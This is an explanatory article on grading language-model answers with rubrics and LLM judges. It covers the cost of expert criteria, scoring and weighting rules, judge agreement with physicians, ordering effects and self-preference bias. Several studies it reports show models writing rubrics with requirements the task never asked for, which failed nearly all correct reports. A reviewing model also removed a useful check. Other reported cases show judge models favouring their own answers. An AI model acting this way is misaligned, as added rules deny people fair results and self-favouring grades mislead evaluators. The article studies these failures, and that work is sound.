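Writing criteria takes experts a long time. Nagl cites about three expert hours for each item in PLawBench, a set of Chinese legal tasks. Zheng and colleagues report 8 to 16 physician hours per case, depending on difficulty, plus 2 to 4 for a second physician to check it. Both figures include writing the question and the rubric. For the 2,500 medical cases, the total would be roughly 35,000 to 40,000 hours. The reported budget of about 1.6 million yuan would then work out to only 40 to 46 yuan an hour, which seems low for hospital doctors, so at least one of these estimates may be far from correct.

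A model can write a list of criteria in seconds, but those criteria may set the wrong standard. Asgari and colleagues compared two lists of checks for each system, six written by a person and 12 by Claude Opus 5.5. A report had to satisfy every check on a list to pass. Both lists rejected all the flawed reports, but the person's list passed 95.8% of the correct ones and the model's only 4.2%. Using a different Claude model as the judge changed these figures by only a few percentage points.

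The model had added requirements that the task did not include, such as recommending how to fix each fault. Requiring every check to pass made the effect worse. If ten checks each independently fail 5% of correct answers, only about 60% of correct answers pass all ten (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). For another list the model wrote, allowing one failed check raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%.

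An unnecessary criterion does less damage in a points rubric like HealthBench's, but it still distorts the scores. If the writer of the fever rubric added 5 points for explaining what causes a fever, the short answer would fall from 8/10 to 8/15. If the long answer included the explanation, it would gain 5 points and win with 11/15.

General criteria can also be too strict. Asgari and colleagues had the model write ten general checks for answers in RAGTruth, a public dataset in which people had marked statements that the source text did not support. The judge passed 80.6% of the answers that people considered faithful to the source when it had no checklist, but only 41.2% when it used the ten checks. The share of unfaithful answers it caught rose only from 88.1% to 95.0%. One check forbade any conclusion the source did not directly state, although answering a question from several passages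 usually requires a little inference.

Other studies also found weaknesses in criteria written by models. Dhole and Agichtein found that a model that saw only the question wrote criteria quite unlike the physicians', and that showing it rubrics for similar questions helped. Different criteria aren't necessarily worse, but Nagl's review concludes that generated rubrics fall short of expert ones in direct comparisons. In one essay study, though, generated rubrics that researchers refined against human-scored essays did as well as detailed human ones. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, a model finds new criteria by comparing pairs of answers, one from a model in training and one from a reference model.

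### Finding the criteria that do the work

With a few dozen answers already labelled good or bad, a rubric writer can see which criteria are useful. Asgari and colleagues used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the parties that produced it. The calculation is simple when an answer must meet every criterion. Each answer that fails is worth one point, split equally among the criteria it failed. The point counts as credit if the answer was labelled bad and as blame if it was labelled good.

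Suppose two checks, A and B, both fail a flawed report. Each gets half a point of credit, and if either were deleted, the other would still catch the report. If A alone fails a second flawed report, A gets a full point and has a *unique catch*, meaning that deleting A would let that report through. If a third check, C, fails only a correct report, it gets a point of blame and should probably be deleted.

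On a larger set of 108 reports, 36 of them correct, the 92 checks in one model-written draft had 34 points of blame in total. Claude Opus then revised the draft after seeing 36 reports labelled "pass" or "fail", and the share of correct reports that passed rose from 5.6% to more than 80%. All the remaining blame came from the 72 checks kept from the draft, while the 23 new checks had none and made 13 of the rubric's 24 unique catches.

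The rubric writer has to recalculate these values after every deletion, because A may become essential once B is gone. A check with no credit may still be valuable if it catches a serious mistake that none of the sample answers made. In the fever rubric, the aspirin criterion would look useless in any sample where no answer recommended aspirin.

### Yes-or-no items or levels

Many rubric writers use yes-or-no criteria because judges agree on them more often. Nagl supports this in a review, but warns that agreement may rise partly because a yes-or-no item records less information. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) uses a finer scale for some of its criteria: 1 if the answer meets the criterion, 0.5 if it partly meets it, 0 if it omits the point, and −0.5 if it makes an error. One answer met one of seven criteria and partly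 met three, so it scored 35.7 out of 100. With yes-or-no marking, it would have scored 14.3 if the judge counted "partly" as no, or 57.1 if the judge counted it as yes. Writers of yes-or-no criteria therefore still have to define how fully an answer must meet a criterion to get a yes.

With Asgari and colleagues' six human-written checks for the security reports, the choice between yes-or-no and 1-to-5 scoring hardly mattered. The judge passed 95.8% of correct reports either way, with a score of 4 or more counting as a pass on each check. Vague scales caused more trouble. When judges rated each report from 1 to 5 on general qualities and only a 5 counted as a pass, Claude Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. The models differed in how readily they gave a 5, and they had no written criterion for when a report deserved one.

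For a quality that comes in degrees, a few levels, each with a description, are probably enough. Walland and Benton's exam markers gained almost nothing by choosing an exact mark within a level.

Two yes-or-no items can also form a scale. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give an example about a haemophilia patient whose bleeding won't stop:

- telling the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences: +10;
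- failing to tell the user to call for emergency help: −10;
- mentioning fluids to support blood pressure: +7;
- giving a specific dose of clotting factor: +8.

The answer they tested mentioned fluids but gave no dose and never said to call for help, so it scored (7 − 10)/25, or −0.12. If it had said near the end to call for help, it would have avoided the deduction and scored 0.28. Saying so at the start would have raised the score to 0.68. Together, the first two criteria separate three levels of performance using only yes-or-no verdicts from the judge.

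### Weights and deductions

In the fever example, the long answer gets two more points than the short one for explaining how to take a temperature. The short answer therefore wins only if the deduction for recommending aspirin is more than 2:

| Deduction for aspirin | Short answer | Long answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 8/10 | 9/10 | long |
| −2 | 8/10 | 8/10 | tie |
| −4 | 8/10 | 6/10 | short |
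| −10 | 8/10 | 0/10 | short |

The two answers and the judge's verdicts on them are the same in every row. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model, points out that longer answers tend to meet more criteria. Small deductions will therefore often favour longer answers even when they contain serious mistakes.

A deduction also lowers the score less when the rubric has more positive points, because the formula divides by their total. The −4 for recommending aspirin lowers the score by 0.4 in a rubric with 10 positive points, but by only 0.2 if the writer adds ten minor criteria worth 1 point each. Anyone who adds positive criteria later should therefore recheck the deductions.

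Zheng and colleagues avoid choosing weights by making every criterion worth the same and deducting no points. They admit that this scoring can't show how serious a mistake is, and leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

Some errors should fail an answer however good the rest of it is. Nagl describes a Polish study of an exam for a board that hears appeals about public contracts. An LLM judge, given the examiners' criteria and a correct analysis of the case, scored three model-written judgments at 85 to 90 points out of 100. The exam committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. Nagl suggests that examiners define such errors in advance and specify either a deduction or a lower grade for them. Nobody has tested whether that would have helped in the Polish case, where the LLM judge would still have had to notice the errors.

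A rubric that allows negative scores also needs a rule for averaging them. Ravichandran and colleagues, who tested their own company's medical assistant, published code that raises each negative score to 0 before averaging. *KMed-31B Technical Report*, which also follows HealthBench's scoring rule, averages all the scores first and then limits only the average to the range from 0 to 1. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes the same method for HealthBench Professional, a later set of conversations with clinicians, so this is probably the intended method. For two answers that score −0.12 and 0.68, limiting only the average gives 0.28, while the company's code gives 0.34. Raising each negative score to 0 can never lower a model's average, and it treats a dangerous answer as no worse than a useless one.

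Whatever the rule, a program should add up the points, because language models sometimes make mistakes in addition.

### Sound answers nobody foresaw

A rubric can lead a grader to mark down a good answer because it takes a route that the rubric's writer didn't think of. German law forbids examiners to mark a solution as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate has argued it consistently. They also may not punish the same error twice, so a student who makes a mistake early on and then reasons correctly from it can still earn points for the later steps.

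Nagl suggests three ways to build this into a rubric. If a dispute affects only the conclusion, a criterion can reward the quality of the argument whichever side the student takes. If a different conclusion leads to different later steps, the rubric needs a separate list for that route. An answer that fits none of the lists should go to a human examiner.

The total is hard to calculate when students can take separate routes through a question. Suppose a case is worth 4 points for deciding whether a contract exists and 6 for deciding how much compensation is due. A student who argues convincingly that there was no contract has no reason to discuss compensation. Scoring this student out of 10 would limit them to 4 points, but scoring them out of 4 could give them full marks for much less work. Nagl says the examiner has to set a rule that gives both routes a comparable chance to earn points.

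Telling the judge to accept alternative answers is easier, but it may not be enough. *BenGER* prompts its judge to give comparable points to defensible alternatives and to assess later steps on the basis of the student's own earlier result. Yet according to Nagl, the judge disagreed most with human graders on presentation and on results reached by a different route from the sample solution. In a Thai bar-exam study, three examiners had read an unclear grading rule in different ways. Of 26 LLM judges, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's, although it was defensible. Nagl found no study that had tested an automatic grader of legal answers with deliberately unusual but correct solutions.

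Using several reference answers may reduce the problem. In *KMed-31B Technical Report*, a model writes criteria after reading answers from four different models, and no criterion may require an answer to resemble any of them in wording, structure or conclusion. Nagl also suggests reserving up to a tenth of the points for unexpected strengths, such as a sound solution that nobody foresaw, as long as the grader gives a written reason.

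An open criterion seems to work for unforeseen omissions. Asgari and colleagues added to each system a real security weakness that the rubric writers hadn't known about. A judge using the human-written checklist caught none of the reports that left it out. A judge whose rubric also required the report to mention every other real weakness in the system caught all of them. That judge had a complete list of the system's contents to compare with the report, which a judge of a legal essay or a medical answer usually lacks.

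### Fixing the version

Answers graded under different rubrics aren't comparable, so the rubric should be final before grading starts. If a grader then finds a fault in it, Nagl recommends issuing a new version, recording the change, and regrading every answer on the criteria that changed.

Asking a model to improve a finished rubric is risky. Asgari and colleagues had Claude Opus review the human-written security checklist four times for gaps and ambiguities. In two trials, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% and 11.1%, mainly because the model again required advice on fixing the faults. The model also removed the open question about other weaknesses from nearly every copy of the second rubric, and in one of its notes it described the question as vague. That rubric had caught every report with an unforeseen omission, but after the reviews it caught 25.0% in one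 trial and 8.3% in the other.

Across all trials with the security reports, the reviewing models deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had caught a flawed report that no other check caught, and only two had failed a correct report. Restricting the model to deleting or merging checks did not harm the security rubrics, but in a test with summaries that people had labelled, it lowered the share of accurate summaries that passed from 78.4% to 70.6%.

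The safest method tested protected every check that came from a person or from labelled answers. It also rejected any change that let through an incorrect report no other check caught, or that failed another correct report. With both rules, nine of ten security rubrics that had got worse when revised freely stayed within five points of their original quality. All the reviewers and judges were Claude models, so other models might make different changes, but a set of labelled answers would reveal those too.

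## Grading against the rubric and checking the grades

Once the rubric is final, grading takes seven steps:

1. Choose a judge model, or several candidates to test against each other.
2. Show the judge one answer at a time, along with the question and the rubric.
3. Ask for a verdict on each criterion, either in separate requests or in a single request for the whole rubric.
4. Add up the points in code.
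5. Grade an empty answer and the reference answer in the same way as the others.
6. Grade some of the answers again and count the verdicts that change.
7. Have experts grade a sample, and compare their verdicts with the judge's.

Steps 1 to 4 are enough to produce scores, but not to find out whether the scores mean anything.

### The request and the reply

HealthBench's grading prompt is worth copying. It gives the judge the conversation, which ends with the answer being graded, and one criterion with its point value. The judge writes a short explanation and returns "true" if the answer meets the criterion or "false" if it doesn't.

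*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, reprints the instructions, which address two likely misreadings. An answer must meet every part of a criterion, but it doesn't need every item in a list that follows "such as" or "for example". For a criterion with negative points, the judge must report whether the answer makes the mistake, regardless of the answer's overall quality. With the fever rubric, a judge that took "true" as praise would mark the aspirin criterion "true" for every answer that left aspirin out, and each would lose 4 points.

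Some of the judge's replies will be unreadable. Hisada and colleagues repeated the request up to ten times and, if that failed, left the case out of that model's score. Zheng and colleagues counted unreadable replies as "not met", which is simpler but marks an answer down for the judge's mistake.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes free software for rubric grading that also lets the judge reply "cannot assess". The user decides how to score this reply. Suppose the judge couldn't tell whether the short fever answer explained how to take a temperature. Leaving the criterion out would give 8/8, counting it as not met would give 8/10, and half credit would give 9/10. The software normally divides by the positive points, as HealthBench does. If a rubric contains only deductions, the answer starts at 1 and loses points in proportion. With possible deductions of 4 and 6, an answer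 that incurs only the 4 would score 0.6.

A few graded examples in the prompt can help a little. On chemistry exam answers, five examples raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%, correcting 54 verdicts but making 32 correct ones wrong. The examples should balance "met" and "not met" verdicts to avoid biasing the judge toward either. Training on graded answers seems to help more, since a much smaller, older model that other researchers trained for this exam reached 86.8%.

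### Separate requests or one request

A judge that sees the whole rubric may grade an answer higher on one criterion because it did well on another, which psychologists call the halo effect. Autorubric therefore sends a separate request for each criterion by default. In September 2026 its developers tested whether this improves accuracy, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports the results. Three inexpensive judges graded 1,021 texts from nine sets with human labels, including chemistry answers, medical replies and essays by English learners. They graded every text twice, once with a separate request for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in a single request.

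| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of separate requests, relative to single requests | 1.82 times | 1.79 times | 1.23 times |
| Accuracy gain from single requests, in points | +1.5 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| The same, without the learner essays | −0.5 | −0.7 | +1.2 |
| Verdicts that differed between the two methods | 24.3% | 11.6% | 22.6% |
| Verdicts that changed on repeating a single request | 13.8% | 7.4% | 12.1% |

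Of the 27 comparisons (three judges on nine sets), 23 showed no clear difference in accuracy. Single requests were clearly better for Luna and Gemini on the learner essays, by about 6 points. They were clearly worse, by about 5 points, for Luna on explanations of everyday questions and for Gemini on general chatbot replies. The essay gains are the best supported after correcting for the number of comparisons, but accuracy on the essays was very low to begin with. Luna matched the human raters' level on 14.1% of its essay verdicts with separate requests and about 20% with single ones. It was too harsh in both cases, and only slightly less so when it saw the whole rubric.

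Accuracy therefore gives little reason to prefer either method, and single requests are cheaper. Using separate requests meant sending 4.9 times as many, but the price less than doubled because the judge has to reason about and explain each verdict either way. A failed reply also loses fewer verdicts when requests are separate. DeepSeek lost 26 verdicts to failures with single requests and nine with separate ones. The rubrics in this test were short, averaging about five criteria. A judge might be more likely to skip something with HealthBench's median of 11 criteria, or the 30 in the Chinese medical cases, so it is worth trying both methods on a few dozen answers first.

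More than half of the differences in verdicts between the methods probably came from ordinary inconsistency, since many verdicts also changed when the researchers resent the same request. Anyone who changes a prompt and gets different verdicts should first check how many change when they rerun the original prompt.

### An experiment with Taiwanese exam questions

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, from August 2026, Jhen-Ke Lin tested how much the choice of judge matters, using 24 open-ended questions from three Taiwanese national exams. The questions cover eight subjects, carry 1 to 25 points each, and ask for short answers, essays or drawings. The models described the drawings in words. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, extracted the questions and rubrics from the exam boards' published files. The boards had published criteria with levels for 18 of the questions and at most a reference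 answer for the other six.

Six cheaper configurations wrote the answers: GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Reasoning effort controls how much a model thinks before it replies. Lin added an empty answer sheet and a sheet of official answers. Each of the six configurations then graded all eight sheets three times, giving 24 grades per sheet each time, for a total of 8 × 6 × 3 × 24 = 3,456 grades.

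The analysis started with the empty and official answers, because agreement between judges would mean little if they couldn't tell a perfect answer from an empty one. The empty answer got zero in all 432 gradings. The official answers, which exist for 16 of the questions, averaged 0.990 of full marks, and only three of their 288 gradings fell below 0.9. Each of the three was a zero from a judge that gave the same answer full marks the other two times. Without the repeated gradings, these zeros would have been hard to recognise as flukes.

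Luna's answers scored 0.790 at low reasoning effort and 0.934 at high effort, though Sonnet's didn't improve. Raising a judge's effort had much less effect, changing the average score it gave by at most 0.006. High effort did make Luna a more consistent judge, reducing the standard deviation of its repeated grades from 0.080 to 0.038. Across all the judges, 73% of repeated gradings were identical. When Lin replaced the two most expensive judges with the two cheapest, the scores of individual answers changed by 0.019 on average.

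Frontier models did no better than the cheaper judges. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, again at three levels of effort, graded every sheet once. On average, each of these six judges differed from the cheaper judges' consensus by 0.030 to 0.039, while each cheaper judge differed from the consensus of the others by 0.023 to 0.042. The judges were close to interchangeable on these questions, but it is less certain that their grades were right, because no human marker graded the answers.

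### Reading the ICC

Lin divided the variation in scores into three parts. The answer under review accounted for 95.6%, the judge's general strictness or leniency for 0.2%, and particular judges' reactions to particular answers for 4.3% (the figures are rounded). The ICC is the answers' share. If *A*, *J* and *R* are the variances from the answers, the judges and the remainder, then:

ICC = *A* / (*A* + *J* + *R*) = 95.6 / (95.6 + 0.2 + 4.3) ≈ .96

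These shares come from the average of three gradings, which evens out some of each judge's inconsistency. For a single grading, the ICC was .922, with a 95% interval from .815 to .966. This figure is more useful because few people will grade everything three times.

An analysis of variance estimates the three parts. With *n* answers and *k* judges, it gives a mean square for the answers, one for the judges and one for the remainder:

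- *A* = (answers' mean square − remainder's mean square) / *k*
- *J* = (judges' mean square − remainder's mean square) / *n*
- *R* = remainder's mean square

For the two judges in the earlier table who mistook length for quality, the mean squares are 15.17, 0.17 and 0.17. So *A* is 15 / 2 = 7.5, *J* is 0 and *R* is 0.17, which gives an ICC of 7.5 / 7.67, or .98.

The ICC depends on how much the answers differ as well as on how well the judges agree. It was .466 on the six questions without published criteria, against .94 or more on the others. The judges disagreed no more than usual on these six, but they gave all the answers similar scores. Suppose judges' scores for the same answer have a standard deviation of 0.04. If the answers themselves vary with a standard deviation of 0.22, the ICC is 0.22² / (0.22² + 0.04²) = .97. If they vary by only 0.043, as they did on the six questions, it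 falls to .54.

The same effect inflates the 95.6% figure. If all the writers do well on an easy question and badly on a hard one, the gap in scores between the two questions counts as variation between answers. Someone who needs a judge to rank several answers to one question should calculate the ICC within questions.

Lin also concludes that one judge is enough, because the average ICC was .923 for panels of two judges and .922 for panels of six. That doesn't follow, because this form of the ICC describes a single judge's grades, so adding judges shouldn't raise it. By the averaging formula given earlier, if one judge reaches .922, the mean of two judges' grades reaches .96 and the mean of six reaches .99. The gain is small because one judge was already very consistent, and averaging can't remove mistakes that all the models share.

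### What the judges need from the rubric

Lin then removed parts of the rubric for the 12 questions with the most detailed criteria and had the same six judges regrade the answers.

| Material given to the judge | ICC | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | .880 | |
| Official answer, without criteria or levels | .888 | +0.016 |
| Neither | .628 | +0.074 |

Removing the criteria and levels had no measurable effect. Removing the official answer as well made the judges more generous and less consistent, and they now gave even the official answers an average of only 0.957 of full marks. On a mathematics question and a civics question, the judges still separated the writers equally well, probably because they could work out the solution themselves. On questions that they could only check against the official answer, the spread between writers fell to about a third. Reasoning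 effort also began to matter, as the scores from judges at low effort changed the most.

The result is narrower than it looks in the table. Three of the 12 questions, all writing tasks, have no official answer, so the judge already had no guidance on them in the second condition. Only five questions showed much difference between the writers to begin with.

It also seems to contradict the German law cases in *GradeLegal*, where GPT-5 gained more from a marking scheme than from a sample solution. But the German study compared GPT-5 with human graders, while Lin's compared models with one another, and six models could agree just as well even if their grades had all moved further from an examiner's. The subjects may also matter, because many of the exam questions have a definite answer, while a legal sample solution shows only one of several good arguments. It therefore makes sense to keep published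 criteria but, for a question with a definite answer, to prepare the reference answer first if there is only time for one.

The six writers' essays scored within 0.04 of one another, both with a 26-level rubric and with no guidance. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may be unable to tell good prose from better prose, and only human marks could show which.

When the rubric consists of a reference answer alone, the judge should break the reference into points and check whether the answer covers each one. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared this with other instructions on 400 answers to ambiguous questions, half of them deliberately incomplete. Three judge models had to say whether the reference fully supported each answer:

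| What the judge does | Accuracy, lowest to highest judge |
|---|---|
| Checks each claim in the answer against the reference | 55.0% to 77.8% |
| Gives one overall verdict | 69.8% to 85.0% |
| Checks whether the answer covers each claim in the reference | 86.8% to 97.5% |

A judge that starts from the answer can confirm every claim in it without noticing what is missing. Starting from the reference used 28% to 29% more tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) than giving an overall verdict. Its advantage is specific to omissions, since all the methods were at least 93% accurate when the bad answers contained common misconceptions. The test also suits the winning method unusually well, because the incomplete answers contained exactly half of the reference's points. On 60 answers that Zhang labelled by hand, by a looser standard, checking the answer's own claims did better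 than an overall verdict.

### Length and self-preference

In Lin's experiment, longer answers to the same question tended to score higher. The typical rank correlation between length and score was between .60 and .74, depending on the judge. But Sonnet and Luna had almost equal average scores (0.875 and 0.868), even though Sonnet's answers were about 520 characters long and Luna's about 230.

An invented example with six answers to one question shows how both can be true:

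| Writer | Length in characters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 200 | 70 |
| Concise | 230 | 80 |
| Concise | 260 | 90 |
| Wordy | 480 | 71 |
| Wordy | 520 | 81 |
| Wordy | 560 | 91 |

The rank correlation between length and score is .71, because an extra sentence from either writer tends to add something the rubric rewards. The wordy writer uses more than twice as many characters as the concise one but scores only one point higher, because the two differ only in style, which the rubric doesn't reward.

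This is evidence that the judges didn't reward length itself, but the comparison covers only two models, and all the long answers came from one of them. If Sonnet's answers were slightly worse in substance and the judges gave a small bonus for length, the two effects would cancel out and produce the same averages. A cleaner test would have one model write a short and a long version of the same content.

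The judges showed no self-preference either. Luna's judges gave Luna's answers 0.874 and Sonnet's answers 0.886, while Sonnet's judges gave Luna's answers 0.861 and Sonnet's 0.864. Both scored Sonnet's answers slightly higher, but the gap was larger with Luna's judges, which is the opposite of what self-preference would produce. Other studies have found self-preference in rubric grading, so results from two model families can't rule it out.

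The experiment also can't show that the rubric prevented these biases. Lin didn't have the judges compare the same answers in pairs, and they might have ignored length and authorship there too.

### How often judges agree with experts

Studies that compare verdicts on single criteria usually report *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The F1 for "met" is 2*b* / (2*b* + *d*), where *b* is the number of criteria that both the judge and the expert marked as met and *d* is the number that only one of them marked as met. The F1 for "not met" is calculated the same way.

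The average matters because one verdict is often much more common than the other. In HealthBench's check of its grader, 77% of the physicians' verdicts were "met". A judge that always replied "met" would agree with them 77% of the time. Its F1 would be .87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro-F1 would be .44. Cohen's kappa would also be low for this judge, but it handles lopsided verdicts poorly. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of models that summarise clinical evidence, therefore reports kappa alongside macro-F1 and another measure of agreement beyond chance.

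GPT-4.1, HealthBench's original grader, reached a macro-F1 of .709. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, agreement between the model and physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, the same range as agreement between physicians. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on medical language models, reports a later check on the same data, in which a smaller open model, Gemma 4 31B, reached .698 and the physicians .672. Both checks used only HealthBench's 34 general criteria, so they provide little evidence of how well models grade the criteria written for single conversations, which make up most of its rubrics.

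*JHealthBench-L*, from November 2026, covers such criteria. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese medicine. Two physicians judged one model-written answer to each conversation without seeing each other's verdicts. They agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria, with a kappa of .51. The scores calculated from their verdicts differed by an average of 0.235 per answer, almost a quarter of full marks.

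A group that included physicians settled the disagreements, and the researchers tested nine judge configurations against the final labels. The table shows five of the configurations.

| Judge | Macro-F1 | Average error in an answer's score | Average score, relative to the final labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning off | .851 | 0.144 | −0.046 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | .850 | 0.187 | −0.087 |
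| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | .846 | 0.184 | −0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, reasoning off | .824 | 0.226 | −0.192 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | .795 | 0.261 | −0.219 |
| One physician against the other | .756 | 0.235 | |

All nine judges agreed with the final labels more than the physicians agreed with each other, but this doesn't make them better than physicians. The final labels settle the physicians' disagreements, so they are easier to match than one doctor's opinion. The two physicians scored about .86 and .90 against the same labels, but these figures are too favourable because their own verdicts went into the labels. A fairer comparison uses 52 of the conversations for which HealthBench has published separate physician verdicts. On these, agreement was only about .67 for judges working in English, compared with .73 between the physicians.

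As in the Taiwanese experiment, a stronger model, or one with reasoning turned on, wasn't necessarily a better judge. Turning reasoning on lowered Qwen's macro-F1 to about .82 and barely changed Sonnet's.

Every judge was also stricter than the final labels, a difference that macro-F1 doesn't measure. Zheng and colleagues found the same with GPT-5.1. Its macro-F1 averaged .759 against two groups of physicians, close to the groups' average of .772 against each other. But GPT-5.1 marked only 36.9% of the criteria as met, while the physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. This strictness had less effect on rankings, since another judge placed four of the same five models at the top. It matters a great deal, however, for the benchmark's ten-criterion threshold, which came from physicians' grading and is harder to reach when GPT-5.1 is the grader.

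Training a judge on particular experts' verdicts can make it agree with them more closely. Zheng and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on physicians' verdicts, which raised its macro-F1 from .777 to .826 on answers from models that were not in its training data.

### Accepting or rejecting a judge

The sample for the expert check should cover the whole range of questions. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), the researchers drew three cases at random for each of 53 conditions, 159 in total. Three senior physicians who had not helped to write the rubrics graded one answer to each case, without seeing the judge's verdicts or one another's. To measure how well a physician does at this task, the researchers compared each physician's verdicts with those of the other two, and a fourth physician decided where the other two disagreed.

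The rule for accepting the judge was less well designed. The judge passed if its macro-F1 was at least the physicians' lower quartile, or if its 95% interval included their average. The second condition makes a below-average judge more likely to pass when the sample is smaller, because a smaller sample gives a wider interval.

Hisada and colleagues avoided this problem. Before running the comparison, they decided to accept a judge only if the whole 95% interval for its difference from the best candidate lay above −0.03, so a small sample makes a judge harder to accept. They would also reject any judge that gave the same verdict across three gradings on fewer than 90% of criteria. Among the judges that passed, they preferred one they could run on their own computers, and then the cheapest. They chose Qwen by this rule, with Gemini at low reasoning as a second judge. Claude Opus also passed,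 but cost about seven times as much per verdict as Gemini.

A grader should use the same judge for every answer. In the HealthBench comparison, Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for single conversations and stricter on the 34 general ones, so no single correction could convert one judge's scores into the other's. *MeditronFO* therefore compares models only under the same judge. If a provider withdraws or updates that judge, the new judge has to regrade the old answers before their scores can be compared with new ones.

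## Where rubric grades go wrong

A judge that agrees well with experts on average can still make the same mistake whenever a certain situation arises. These mistakes come from the layout of the prompt, the judge, the rubric or the experts, so they need different fixes.

### The order of levels and criteria

Grading a criterion with five described levels is like answering a multiple-choice question, because the judge picks one option from a list. Language models often favour options in certain positions, and Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues found that models also do this when grading (*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, 2026).

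They gave six judges a 1-to-5 rubric in ten different orders. Five were rotations of the ascending list (1-2-3-4-5, 2-3-4-5-1 and so on) and five were rotations of the descending one, so each level stood in each place exactly twice. Whatever scores the answers deserve, a judge that ignores the order should then choose the option in each place 20% of the time. On summaries of news articles, some judges were far from this:

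| Judge | Chose the first level listed | Chose the last level listed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

When the levels run from 1 to 5, as they usually do, Gemma's bias raises scores and GPT-OSS-20B's lowers them, so either is easy to mistake for ordinary generosity or strictness. Changing the number of levels didn't remove the bias, but for five of the six judges it was weakest with three or five levels and strongest with two or nine.

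The order of the criteria also affects the scores when a judge grades several criteria in one request. Xu and colleagues varied the order of six criteria for stories and four for summaries. In 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion, the average score depended on the criterion's place in the list. The gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring places averaged 0.2 to 0.5 points on the five-point scale, depending on the judge, and was at most 0.80.

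Such shifts can change which answer wins. Among four answers to the same prompt, the winner under the usual order of levels differed from the winner under an average over ten orders on 15% to 41% of prompts. Position bias can't explain all of this, because GPT-OSS-120B had almost none and its winner still changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. Scores from a single fixed order are mostly whole numbers, so many of the changed winners were probably tied or nearly tied with another answer.

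An evaluator can detect both effects by regrading a sample with the levels or the criteria in reverse order and comparing the grades with those from a rerun in the original order.

Telling the judge to ignore the order of the levels had almost no effect, and describing the levels in running prose instead of a list made the bias about a fifth stronger. Adding worked examples for both ends of the scale weakened it by about a third. The best remedy was to grade each answer several times with the levels in different orders and average the scores. Using three orders produced 70% of the improvement in correlation with human ratings that ten orders did, and using five produced 87%. Grading ten times in the same order produced only 8% of that improvement. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones.

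Averaging over orders is worthwhile only if the judge has a strong bias to begin with. It clearly beat a fixed order in 8 of 12 tests, by at most 0.083 in correlation. The study left out the leading closed models, so anyone using one of those should run the reversal test first. A simpler way to deal with the order of criteria is to send each criterion in its own request.

### Judges that grade their own family

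In April 2026, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* tested whether models favor their own answers even when the criteria are objective. It used two benchmarks whose criteria a program can check. IFEval's criteria are rules such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench's are tests that code must pass. Twelve models produced answers, and each then judged all twelve sets without running any code.

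The measure looks only at criteria that an answer really failed:

self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A lenient judge raises both shares, so leniency alone leaves the ratio at 1. The table shows the largest judge from each of five model families, plus GPT-OSS-120B. HealthBench has no program to check its criteria, so a majority vote of five judge models served as the correct grade there.

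| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

The evidence is strongest for code. GPT-5's ratio of 20 there is high partly because it rarely passed other models' faulty code, which makes the denominator very small. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically clear for only two.

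Strong models may also make subtler mistakes, which any judge would find harder to catch. To check this, the researchers compared answers that were about equally hard to judge. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and fell to 0 in the easiest. The cause may still not be favouritism, because a model that misunderstood a programming problem when it wrote the code may misunderstand it again when it grades. That would distort the scores just as much. But a judge's recognition of its own answers seems to play some part. Among the nine judges with downloadable weights, the ratio on code was 1.88 for answers that the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for answers that it didn't.

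On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave its own answers about 4.6 points out of 100 more than its general leniency would explain, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave its own almost 11 more. Self-preference was especially likely on criteria with negative points and on those about communication or emergency referrals. The Llama judges graded their own answers more harshly than others'.

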